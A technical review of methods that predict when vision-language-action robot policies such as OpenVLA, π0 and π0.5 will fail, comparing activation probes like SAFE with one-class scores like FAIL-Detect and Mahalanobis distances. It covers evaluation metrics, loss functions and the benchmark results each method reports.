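# Predicting failure in generalist robot policies from their internal activations

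## How generalist robot policies act and what a failure monitor does

A generalist robot policy is a learned model that controls a robot across many tasks. It takes in camera images, usually some readings from the robot's joints, and a plain-language instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and it outputs movement commands. Most current generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images and text from web data, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

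VLAs still fail often, mostly when the task is new to them. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks from the training data and 30 to 60 percent on unfamiliar ones. Nothing in the policy makes it stop when an attempt goes wrong. In some of the rollouts (single attempts at a task) shown in the paper, the gripper misses the object and the arm makes the placing motion anyway. A failure monitor is a much smaller program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the attempt looks likely to fail, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. Some monitors use only the commands that the policy sends to the robot, while others use the policy's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute as they turn images into commands.

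### Action tokens and flow matching

One way to get actions from a language model is to treat them as text. *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) does this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Each action is seven numbers that specify how to move the arm and gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token, one of the units of text that a language model reads and writes. These tokens replace the 256 least used ones in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts an action's seven tokens one after another, and software converts them back into numbers. It produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card.

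Dexterous robots need far higher command rates, at which binning causes a problem. When a robot takes 50 commands a second, each command is nearly the same as the one before, so a model can reach a low training error by copying the previous token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by compressing a whole stretch of future commands into a short string of tokens, using the cosine transform used in JPEG images. The paper's policy, π0-FAST, still predicts one token at a time, computing a probability distribution over the next token each time. A monitor can measure how spread out that distribution is, a quantity called the output entropy.

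Flow-matching policies have no such distribution to measure. The best-known is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built at the company Physical Intelligence. It joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language backbone to a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which produces the movements. To choose the next 50 actions, the policy starts from 50 actions' worth of random noise. The action expert computes a direction in which to change them, the policy moves them a tenth of the way, and the cycle repeats ten times:

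A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here A is the set of 50 actions, o is the observation (images, instruction and joint readings), and v is the direction that the action expert computes. In training, the network receives demonstrated actions mixed with noise and learns the direction back to the originals. π0 outputs continuous commands without token probabilities, so measuring its uncertainty about the next move requires running it several times from different noise and comparing the outputs.

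Later models mix the two designs. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained π0.5 first on action tokens and added the flow-matching action expert afterwards. When it runs, π0.5 first outputs a subtask as text ("pick up the plate") and then generates movements for it. GR00T N1 (NVIDIA, 2025), a model for humanoid robots, also pairs a vision-language backbone with a flow-matching action module. It produces 16 actions at a time in four steps.

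### Chunks and replanning

Researchers call such a block of future actions an action chunk. The robot rarely carries out the whole chunk. On robots that take 50 commands a second, π0 executes 25 of its 50 actions over half a second, then takes new images and generates a new chunk. On slower robots, it executes 16 actions over 0.8 seconds. Until the next chunk, the arm moves without new information from the cameras.

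The policy computes new activations only when it runs, so a monitor that reads them can update its estimate at most about once or twice a second on π0. A monitor without access to the policy's internals can compare consecutive chunks instead. The unexecuted tail of the old chunk covers the same moments as the start of the new one, and a large difference between them means that the policy has changed its plan. OpenVLA outputs a single action at a time, so it has no overlap to compare.

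### Where a monitor can read activations

In a token policy, the obvious place to read activations is the last layer, just before the model turns them into token probabilities. Each token has its own vector, and a monitor has to reduce several of them to one. Gu and colleagues tried the first vector, the last, the average, and the first and last joined, and kept whichever worked best on tasks the monitor had trained on.

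A monitor can read activations from two places in a flow-matching policy, the backbone and the action expert. The backbone processes the images and the instruction once per chunk of actions. The action expert runs at every denoising step and computes a vector for each action each time, so a 50-action chunk denoised in ten steps produces 500 vectors.

The choice affects what a monitor can detect. In π0, the action expert draws on the backbone's activations, but the backbone, which handles images and text, receives neither the joint readings nor the planned actions. Information also flows one way in GR00T N1, where the action module reads the backbone's twelfth layer. A monitor on either backbone therefore works from an encoding of the scene and the instruction, with no direct record of the movement the policy is about to make. Gu and colleagues read π0 at the action expert. Podolinsky, Yang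 and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, read the backbones of π0.5 and of GR00T N1.7, a newer model that NVIDIA lists at 3 billion parameters. Both groups describe their method as probing internal features, but the features hold rather different information, which could explain some of the differences in their results.

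### One rollout, from start to label

Whatever it reads, a monitor has three parts. At each policy step t it computes a score s(t), higher when failure seems more likely; the score need not be a probability. It has a threshold h, which may be constant or vary over the course of the rollout. And it raises an alarm the first time the score reaches the threshold:

alarm time = the smallest t for which s(t) ≥ h

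If the score never gets there, the rollout passes without an alarm.

Gu and colleagues follow one rollout in which π0-FAST has to move a pot. At first, the activations resemble those of successful runs. Midway through, the robot drops the pot, and the activations move into a region shared with other failed runs. The drop is the failure onset. Podolinsky and colleagues define onset as the earliest point when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, the point when a human operator would take over.

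When Podolinsky and colleagues ran π0.5 on simulated household tasks, failures in which the robot knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object began at 11.9 seconds on average, and an attempt that never succeeded ran to 25.9 seconds. The policy ran four times a second, so a monitor would have had close to 50 scores before a typical failure of the first kind. If the robot drops a pot at 11.9 seconds and the score crosses the threshold at 10.5, the alarm comes 1.4 seconds before the drop, which may be enough time to stop the arm. If the score crosses at 14 seconds, the monitor still correctly identifies the rollout as a failure, but too late to prevent the drop.

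The whole rollout gets one label, success or failure, decided at the end. Both versions above are labeled failures. If the robot had picked the pot up again and finished the task, the rollout would be labeled a success, and the same alarm at 10.5 seconds would count as a false alarm, even if it seemed reasonable at the time.

### Measures of ranking and of timing

At a given threshold, a monitor's true-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it raises an alarm, and its false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it does so. A successful rollout counts as a false positive if the monitor's score crosses the threshold even once, so a monitor that checks the robot a hundred times during a rollout has a hundred chances to raise a false alarm.

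Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, most researchers report the AUROC, the area under the curve of the first rate plotted against the second. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing it requires a single score for each rollout, and Gu and colleagues use the highest score the rollout reached.

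A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If its score jumps only after the pot has hit the floor, it may rank every failure above every success, but every alarm comes too late. Gu and colleagues therefore also report detection time, which is the point of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout's length, averaged over failed rollouts, with a missed failure counting as 1. An alarm at 10.5 seconds in the 25.9-second rollout has a detection time of 0.41. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the AUROC from only the first quarter of each rollout. Both approaches measure time relative to the length of the attempt, not to when things went wrong. A detection time of 0.41 is early for the pot but late for a rollout in which π0.5 takes an object to the wrong destination, because those failures began at 6.8 seconds on average.

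Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before the onset of the failure, which gives an early true-positive rate. They plot this against the false-positive rate, but only up to 40 percent, because they argue that nobody would deploy a monitor that interrupts more successes than that. They then divide the area under this part of the curve by 0.4, so that a perfect monitor gets 100 percent.

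A random score assigned to each rollout at the start gets about 20 percent on this measure, compared with 50 percent on an ordinary AUROC. Such a score flags failures and successes equally often, so at a false-positive rate of x it catches a share x of failures. The area under that line from 0 to 0.4 is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.20. If the score is instead fresh random noise at every step, and onset comes after half as many steps as a successful rollout takes, fewer alarms fall in time and the figure drops to about 11 percent. Podolinsky and colleagues report 47.9 percent for their probe with π0.5 on tasks held out from training, which is more than twice the 20 percent chance level, although the same number would be slightly below chance as an ordinary AUROC.

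### The test suites

Collecting failures on real robots is slow and sometimes expensive, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. The same few simulation suites recur throughout the literature.

| Suite | What it contains |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulated tabletop tasks; most monitoring studies use LIBERO-10, its set of ten long tasks |
| LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO with controlled changes to such things as camera angle, lighting and layout |
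| LIBERO-Pro | LIBERO with changed objects, starting positions, instructions or surroundings, as a check against memorised motions |
| LIBERO-X | Tasks at five levels of departure from the training conditions |
| LIBERO-Occ | LIBERO with the main camera's view partly blocked |
| SimplerEnv | Simulated copies of real robot set-ups, in which policies trained on real data run without further training |
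| RoboCasa | Household tasks, from single actions to multi-stage jobs such as preparing coffee |
| RoboTwin | Simulated tasks for robots with two arms |

The harder variants exist partly because the original has become too easy. In Gu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7 percent of LIBERO-10 rollouts, π0-FAST in 60.2 percent and π0 in 85.2 percent. A policy that rarely fails produces few failures to train a monitor on. Podolinsky and colleagues had to block the camera in half of their LIBERO-10 rollouts to get enough failures, and even then π0.5 failed in only 110 of 500.

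### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should learn from. Gu and colleagues, and later Podolinsky and colleagues, collect both successful and failed rollouts and train a probe, a small model that takes the policy's activations as input and predicts failure. They assume that failures on different tasks have something in common inside the policy, so that a probe trained on some tasks will work on others. The drawback is that training the probe requires a set of failed rollouts.

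A second group of monitors learns only from successful runs. These monitors model what activations or other signals look like in those runs and score each new moment by how far it lies from them. Nobody has to cause failures to gather the data or guess in advance how the robot will fail. Xu and colleagues argued for such one-class scores in 2025 with a comparison called FAIL-Detect, on policies that each performed a single task. Gu and colleagues object that a generalist policy meets new tasks all the time, and that an unfamiliar task does not necessarily mean the policy is failing.

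Huang and colleagues argue against monitoring a policy's activations because they mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a probe overfits to the tasks it trained on. Reading activations also requires white-box access, which the owner of a closed model may not give. Their monitor instead uses the size of each action chunk, its agreement with the previous chunk, the task description and the time elapsed. If they are right, activations add little to what a monitor can already get from the policy's commands.

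## The case for probes trained on successful and failed runs

Probing a robot policy for signs of failure follows earlier work on false statements in language models. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed each sentence to a language model and recorded the model's activations. They then trained a small neural network to tell true from false on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, the network was right 71 percent of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA 2, where guessing would give 50 percent. When they showed OPT a few labeled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it was right only 54 percent of the time.

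The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the layer. In OPT, it was 64 percent at the last of the 32 layers and 71 percent at the twentieth. In LLaMA 2, it was 71 percent at the last layer and 83 percent at the middle one. The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had generated itself, which are more comparable to a robot policy's own actions. Its best accuracy on those was 64 percent, or 71 percent after Azaria and Mitchell tuned the decision threshold on some of them.

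Later work on language models has mostly found that such probes do not transfer to different kinds of task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between three sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between different kinds of task, such as trivia and arithmetic. Training on a mixture of the other datasets did not fix this. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise reports near-random performance outside the training data.

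Probes might transfer better between robot tasks. The probes that Azizian and colleagues trained did transfer between similar tasks, and most manipulation tasks are similar in that they consist of reaching, grasping and placing. A missed grasp is much the same event whether the object is a carrot or a can of soup. If a policy's activations reflect that event, a probe trained on runs with carrots could also work on runs with soup cans.

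### The failure zone

Gu and colleagues found the first evidence for this when they ran π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and plotted vectors from its last layer in two dimensions. They used t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together, and gave it no information about tasks or outcomes. When they coloured the points by outcome, failed rollouts from different tasks were in the same region, which they call the "failure zone", and successful rollouts stayed outside it. In the dropped-pot rollout described earlier, the activations entered the zone partway through. Azizian and colleagues saw the reverse when they used t-SNE on language models: the activations formed a separate cluster for most kinds of task, and separated less by whether the answer was right or wrong.

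Gu and colleagues conclude that VLAs have high-level knowledge of success and failure that is common to different tasks. But activations from failed runs could be similar across tasks simply because the camera images are. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its movements usually become unstable and the arm ends up in a strange position, partly outside the camera's view, which looks much the same whatever the task was.

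The map for π0 on LIBERO also has a failure zone, but the map for OpenVLA does not. When OpenVLA fails, the robot often freezes or shakes in one place. This produces many nearly identical vectors, which appear as small blobs scattered across the map. For π0-FAST on a real robot, successes and failures are not visibly separate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real-robot tasks were too diverse for their failures to have a common meaning.

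A two-dimensional t-SNE plot leaves out most of the structure in vectors with thousands of dimensions, so a probe may still separate successful runs from failed ones when the plot does not. This seems to be the case with OpenVLA, where a trained probe did better than every other method tested.

### From activations to a failure score

SAFE, the monitor that Gu and colleagues built, first reduces the policy's activations at each step to a single vector, e_t. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, it pools the vectors of the output tokens. For π0, it pools the action expert's vectors separately over the actions in the chunk and over the denoising steps. It uses only the last layer, which was not the best in either of the language models that Azaria and Mitchell tested. Gu and colleagues leave combining several layers to future work.

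They trained two kinds of probe on these vectors. SAFE-MLP is a two-layer network, g, that looks at each step separately. A sigmoid function σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the sum so far:

s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + σ(g(e_2)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The score can never go down, so even in a successful rollout it can only rise or level off. In some of the examples on the SAFE project page, it levels off once the robot has finished the task.

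The training loss for SAFE-MLP is

L_MLP = Σ_i [ y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t ]

where i runs over rollouts, and y_i is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 if it succeeded. After t steps the score cannot exceed t, so the first term pushes the scores of failed rollouts towards their maximum, and the second pushes the scores of successful ones towards zero.

Because the score is a running sum, this loss gives most weight to the start of a rollout. Write p_τ for the network's output at step τ, and T for the number of steps. For a failed rollout,

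Σ_t (t − s_t) = Σ_τ (T − τ + 1)(1 − p_τ)

Each score includes the outputs of all steps so far, so in a rollout of 100 steps the first step's output counts 100 times and the last step's counts once. This pushes the probe to predict failure from the opening images, before anything has gone wrong. That helps if those images contain a real warning, such as an awkwardly placed object, but it also rewards the probe for recognising which tasks the policy tends to fail.

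SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its score is s_t = σ(LSTM(e_1, …, e_t)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and can fall again if the robot recovers. It trains on the standard cross-entropy loss:

L_LSTM = − Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i log s_t + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_t) ]

Here every step has the same weight. For both probes, Gu and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer outcome, so that a probe for a policy that usually succeeds could not do well by always predicting success. They also penalised large network weights to limit overfitting. SAFE decides when to raise an alarm by comparing the score with a conformal threshold, which is set using the scores of held-out successful rollouts and changes during a rollout.

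Both losses need only one label per rollout. Every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure, including the steps before the robot dropped the pot. The labels are easy to collect because a simulator can assign them automatically and a person watching a real robot only has to note whether it succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues object that a probe trained this way may learn to recognize a rollout that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail.

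Other researchers have varied this method. *VLA-Scope* (2026), for example, averages the representations over time instead of adding up scores, then feeds the average and features of the robot's actions into a logistic regression.

### Results on held-out tasks

In simulation, Gu and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts of each of its ten tasks. They held out three randomly chosen tasks as unseen. They trained the probe on 210 rollouts, 60 percent of those from the other seven tasks, and tested it on the rest to get the score on seen tasks. They also tested an open reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, which has two simulated robots. Each robot had four tasks, one of them unseen, with 100 rollouts per task. They repeated the experiments with different choices of unseen tasks.

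They compared SAFE with four families of baselines:

- Token uncertainty comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its action tokens. It takes either the negative log-probability of the chosen tokens or the entropy, and either the average or the highest value among the tokens.
- Sample disagreement measures how much several actions drawn for the same moment differ, in total or separately for the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper. Cluster entropy groups similar samples and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.
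- STAC measures how far consecutive action chunks disagree where they overlap, using several samples of each. STAC-Single does the same with one sample.
- Distance and novelty scores use the same activations as SAFE and measure how close they lie to the activations of earlier rollouts.

The table gives the AUROC in percent, with seen tasks first and unseen tasks second. A dash means the method does not apply, because π0 has no token probabilities and OpenVLA's single actions do not overlap. Each average covers only the policies the method applies to.

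| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, highest | 50.3 / 53.8 | 61.3 / 69.4 | – | – | 55.8 / 61.6 |
| Token probability, average | 44.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.0 | – | – | 48.3 / 54.8 |
| Token entropy, highest | 52.9 / 53.1 | 46.7 / 63.0 | – | – | 49.8 / 58.0 |
| Token entropy, average | 45.3 / 50.0 | 50.9 / 58.6 | – | – | 48.1 / 54.3 |
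| Sample variance, whole action | 62.8 / 65.4 | 77.0 / 74.5 | 77.2 / 75.2 | 68.4 / 67.9 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
| Sample variance, position | 55.3 / 59.0 | 78.2 / 80.0 | 49.4 / 54.7 | 63.3 / 55.9 | 61.5 / 62.4 |
| Sample variance, rotation | 47.9 / 55.3 | 80.9 / 77.3 | 52.9 / 61.1 | 58.1 / 62.1 | 59.9 / 63.9 |
| Sample variance, gripper | 61.8 / 64.5 | 76.8 / 74.4 | 77.2 / 75.2 | 69.2 / 69.3 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
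| Cluster entropy | 50.2 / 51.4 | 80.2 / 80.5 | 76.2 / 72.1 | 68.3 / 73.7 | 68.7 / 69.4 |
| STAC | – | 83.1 / 85.3 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 60.7 / 62.2 | 63.5 / 65.1 |
| STAC-Single | – | 85.5 / 81.2 | 68.5 / 69.4 | 68.7 / 70.4 | 74.2 / 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.0 / 58.9 | 93.6 / 83.8 | 77.1 / 74.3 | 88.4 / 52.8 | 80.3 / 67.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 66.0 / 55.2 | 92.0 / 84.1 | 75.6 / 70.7 | 89.7 / 68.4 | 80.9 / 69.6 |
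| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 67.1 / 69.5 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 70.3 | 90.2 / 71.3 | 81.3 / 73.9 |
| PCA-KMeans distance | 57.2 / 55.1 | 68.5 / 57.1 | 64.9 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 61.2 | 64.4 / 58.4 |
| RND (novelty network) | 52.6 / 46.9 | 88.7 / 81.6 | 71.9 / 69.4 | 85.1 / 65.9 | 74.6 / 65.9 |
| LogpZO (novelty network) | 61.6 / 52.9 | 91.5 / 83.1 | 76.8 / 73.2 | 88.8 / 74.7 | 79.7 / 71.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 70.2 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 84.5 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 88.9 / 80.1 | 82.3 / 77.0 |
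| SAFE-MLP | 72.7 / 73.5 | 90.1 / 80.4 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 89.5 / 84.8 | 81.4 / 78.0 |

SAFE-MLP has the highest average on unseen tasks, at 78.0, compared with 73.9 for cosine nearest neighbours and 73.7 for STAC-Single. Token uncertainty averages at most 61.6 over the two policies that have tokens, and is close to chance for OpenVLA.

The strongest evidence for a common failure signal is that SAFE's scores drop only slightly on new tasks. On seen tasks, cosine nearest neighbours score 81.3 and SAFE-MLP scores 81.4. On unseen tasks, the nearest-neighbour score drops by about seven points and SAFE-MLP's by about three. The trained network therefore seems to pick out features that matter across tasks, whereas cosine distance counts every feature, including those that merely identify the task. The true gap between seen and unseen tasks is, if anything, smaller than the measured one, because Gu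 and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the seen tasks, which inflates the seen-task scores.

However, most of SAFE-MLP's lead comes from SimplerEnv. It beats cosine nearest neighbours there by 13.5 points, but on the three LIBERO policies its average lead is about one point. The test of transfer is also narrowest on SimplerEnv, where each robot has only one unseen task. Scores there vary a lot with the choice of task, with a standard deviation of 8 points for SAFE-MLP and 12 for cosine nearest neighbours.

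For two of the three LIBERO policies, the best method on unseen tasks samples several actions. STAC scored 85.3 for π0-FAST, just above cosine nearest neighbours and SAFE-LSTM. For π0, the variance of the gripper command scored 75.2, and SAFE-MLP 73.3. These differences are small compared with the variation between task splits, but they show that activations do not always predict failure better than sampled actions. The stronger argument for SAFE is its consistency. STAC falls below chance for π0 on LIBERO, and gripper variance trails SAFE-MLP by 9 points for OpenVLA and by more than 15 on SimplerEnv.

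Rollout length could have distorted these results. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so a monitor could get a perfect score just by counting steps, and SAFE-MLP's running sum could easily track the step count. Gu and colleagues therefore cut every LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest one for the same task before computing the AUROC.

The comparison with output-based methods is also somewhat uneven. Those methods are fixed formulas, while SAFE is a network trained on labeled outcomes, so some of its advantage may come from the training rather than the activations. This unevenness can make a large difference in language models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's outputs into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states to that baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended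 questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

### Baselines that also learned from failures

The table cannot settle whether a monitor needs failed rollouts at all, because the distance and novelty baselines had them too. Gu and colleagues stored the training activations in two sets, one from successful rollouts and one from failed rollouts, and computed

s_t = d(e_t, E_succ) − d(e_t, E_fail)

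where d is the distance from the current activations to a set. For the nearest-neighbour versions, it is the average distance to the k closest stored vectors. The score is high when the activations are far from past successes and close to past failures. A one-class score would use only the first term.

In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues trained two novelty networks, RND and LogpZO, on successful rollouts alone to learn what normal observations and actions look like. Gu and colleagues instead applied these networks to the policy's activations. They again used both kinds of run, training one copy of each network on successes and another on failures, then subtracting the failure copy's score from the success copy's.

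Giving every method the same data was a reasonable way to make the comparison fair. The comparison shows that, on average, a small trained network uses labeled failures better than a distance does. It doesn't measure how much the failures themselves contribute. Scoring each step by d(e_t, E_succ) alone on the same rollouts would measure this, but the table doesn't include that experiment.

The distance scores still support part of the case. They involve no training beyond the choice of a few settings, yet cosine nearest neighbours reach 84.6 for π0-FAST on unseen tasks. The difference between success and failure in that policy's activations is clear enough to detect by simple comparison with stored examples.

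### Real robots

Gu and colleagues also ran π0-FAST on a real Franka arm, with 13 tasks that included closing a door, pressing a button, unfolding a cloth and stacking one block on another. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts per task, 780 in total, and held out three tasks at a time. Recognising the task does not help to predict the outcome, because every task has the same share of failures. The length of a rollout does not help either, because all rollouts of a task run for the same number of steps, whether or not the robot succeeds.

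| Method | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| LogpZO | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Token entropy, highest | 59.2 | 53.5 |
| STAC-Single | 45.2 | 38.0 |

SAFE-MLP again does best, but on unseen tasks its AUROC falls by almost 23 points, to 64.2. It leads Euclidean nearest neighbours by about four points, and each method's standard deviation across five task splits is five to six points. Gu and colleagues left out the methods that need several samples, which slow the policy too much for use on a real robot.

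The high score on seen tasks shows that π0-FAST's activations contain information about failure on a real robot, but much of it seems to be specific to the task. This fits what Azizian and colleagues found in language models, where probes transferred between similar tasks but not between different ones. The tasks in LIBERO-10 largely involve picking up objects on a tabletop and putting them somewhere, while the real-robot tasks include unfolding a cloth and pressing a button, which have little in common.

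Results from one policy on one arm are weak evidence about real robots in general. The conference slides for *SAFE* also list a real-world test with OpenVLA on a WidowX arm, and the code release includes those rollouts, so other researchers can check how well a probe transfers to that setup.

### The cost of collecting failures

The usual objection to this kind of probe is that somebody has to collect the failures. If a policy succeeds nine times out of ten, it takes about 300 attempts to get 30 failures on a single task, and on a real robot some of those failures will break something. Failures also become harder to collect as policies improve. At π0's success rate on LIBERO-10, the 210 training rollouts would contain only about 31 failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trained a SAFE-style probe for π0 on only 16 failures and 436 successes from LIBERO-Spatial,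 an easier set of tasks.

They found that small changes to a task can produce failures more efficiently. They reran the policy after adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, without changing what the robot had to do. In the training set, 15 of the 87 altered rollouts (17 percent) failed, compared with less than 4 percent of the originals. Adding altered rollouts to both the training data and the data used to set the threshold improved failure detection under changed conditions, in simulation and on a real robot.

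Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a probe entirely in simulation and used real rollouts only to set its threshold. This worked better than training and calibrating on their smaller set of real rollouts, so simulated failures may be able to replace some of the real ones in training.

Performance on real robots was still weak in absolute terms. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Averaged over a range of alarm settings, it was 0.41 for π0 on a real robot with ordinary SAFE and 0.54 with the altered rollouts. A monitor that raised an alarm on every rollout would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the test rollouts failed. With π0-FAST, the altered rollouts raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for raising an alarm on every rollout.

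Gu and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that one probe can serve many tasks. According to the *SAFE* slides, earlier methods required new rollouts and a new detector for each new task. A multitask probe needs rollouts only from an initial set of tasks and trains in less than a minute, so nearly all of the effort goes into collecting those rollouts.

This answer holds only to the extent that the probe transfers to new tasks. In the simulations, SAFE-MLP scored about three points lower on tasks it had not trained on, so collecting failures for each new task would hardly be worth the effort. On the Franka arm it scored 23 points lower, so an operator who added a task there would still have good reason to collect failures for it.

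## The case for confidence scores learned from successes alone

Anyone who trains a robot policy by imitation already has plenty of successes, because the policy learns from correct human demonstrations. Failures are scarcer, and they come in many forms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy with a simple task, placing a square nut on a peg. In different rollouts, the nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others.

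A one-class score, learned from successful runs alone, avoids this problem in principle, but a run can look nothing like the demonstrations and still succeed.

### Random networks and reversed flows

Xu and colleagues built a monitor called FAIL-Detect and tested it on single-task policies. It can use any of several scores, most of which take the policy's observations as input. These observations combine image features, from an encoder trained together with the policy, with the robot's own position readings.

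One of the scores is random network distillation (RND). It starts with a network f_T whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f, learns to reproduce the outputs of the first on data from successful demonstrations. The score is the squared difference between the two,

s_RND = ‖f_T(O, A) − f(O, A)‖²

where O is the observation and A the planned actions. On inputs similar to the demonstrations, the second network has learned the right outputs and the difference is small. On unfamiliar inputs it has had no practice, and because the first network's outputs are arbitrary, it has no general rule to fall back on.

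The score that did best, logpZO, was new. It uses flow matching, the technique by which π0 turns noise into actions, but runs from data to noise. In training, Xu and colleagues mix each observation O with random noise Z in a proportion s between 0 and 1, and a network f learns the direction from one to the other:

f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O

When the robot runs, a single step from the current observation estimates the matching noise, Z′ = O + f(O, 0), and the score is ‖Z′‖². Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should produce typical noise, and an unfamiliar one a vector longer than typical noise.

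With only one step, the score is simpler than that. At s = 0, the network's input is the observation alone, which contains no information about Z. Its best prediction is the average of Z − O over all possible noise, which is −O, so Z′ is close to zero. The network learns to cancel familiar observations, and logpZO measures how badly it does this on new ones. The score is therefore a prediction error, much like RND, and not really an estimate of how probable the observation is.

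Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as hanging up a tool or passing a hammer between two arms. They ran each task normally and with the camera raised 10 centimetres partway through. On a real two-armed robot, they tested folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They also tested altered versions that started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or with a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones.

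Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. Chance is 50 percent. The best confidence score for each task averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because the best score differed between tasks and the operator would have to pick one beforehand. The safest choice was logpZO, which ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, against 10 for RND. Its alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping from the gripper. However, the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

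### Distance in a policy's last layer

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to VLAs already fine-tuned for the tasks at hand, using π0.5 and a smaller model called X-VLA. One of its two scores, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, uses the action expert's vectors just before a final linear layer converts them into actions.

In a flow-matching policy, these vectors depend on the random starting noise as well as the scene, so the same image produces different vectors each time. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by reusing one noise sample for every observation. They run the action expert once with this sample, at the start of denoising. Later, the partly denoised actions depend on the scene, so no single sample would be plausible for every observation.

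After fine-tuning, they run the policy over its training data and compute a mean μ_s and a covariance matrix Σ_s for each position s in the action chunk. The covariance matrix records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new observation with feature vectors f_s, the score is

score = max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

In practice, they add a small constant to the diagonal of each Σ_s so that it can be inverted reliably.

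Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions, with a mean of zero, no correlation, and variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared distance of a point (x, y) would then be x²/4 + y²/0.25. The point (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. Both are two units from the mean, but training points often lie that far out in the first direction and hardly ever in the second. The average score of the training points is 2, with each dimension contributing 1, so a score of 1 is ordinary and 16 is extreme.

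The score for a chunk is the maximum over its positions, so one odd planned action is enough to trigger an alarm. If one of 50 positions scores 16 and the other 49 score 1, the chunk scores 16, whereas an average would give 1.3.

Keeping separate statistics for each position greatly improves failure prediction. Seligmann and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. An uninformative score has an area equal to the share of rollouts that fail. On a real task called Mixer, the area for X-VLA was 0.98 with separate statistics and 0.74 with a single mean and covariance for all positions. For π0.5, the areas were 0.77 and 0.54.

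The choice of distance seems to matter less. Seligmann and colleagues trained RND and logpZO on the same fixed-noise features from π0.5, and the two methods averaged 0.73 and 0.76 over six real tasks, compared with 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no training. But RND's average fell to 0.49 when they gave it features computed with fresh noise at all denoising steps. If the features in Gu and colleagues' tests of SAFE on π0 came from ordinary denoising runs, the distance scores may have been at a disadvantage there, because a plain distance cannot learn to ignore variation caused by noise the way a trained probe can.

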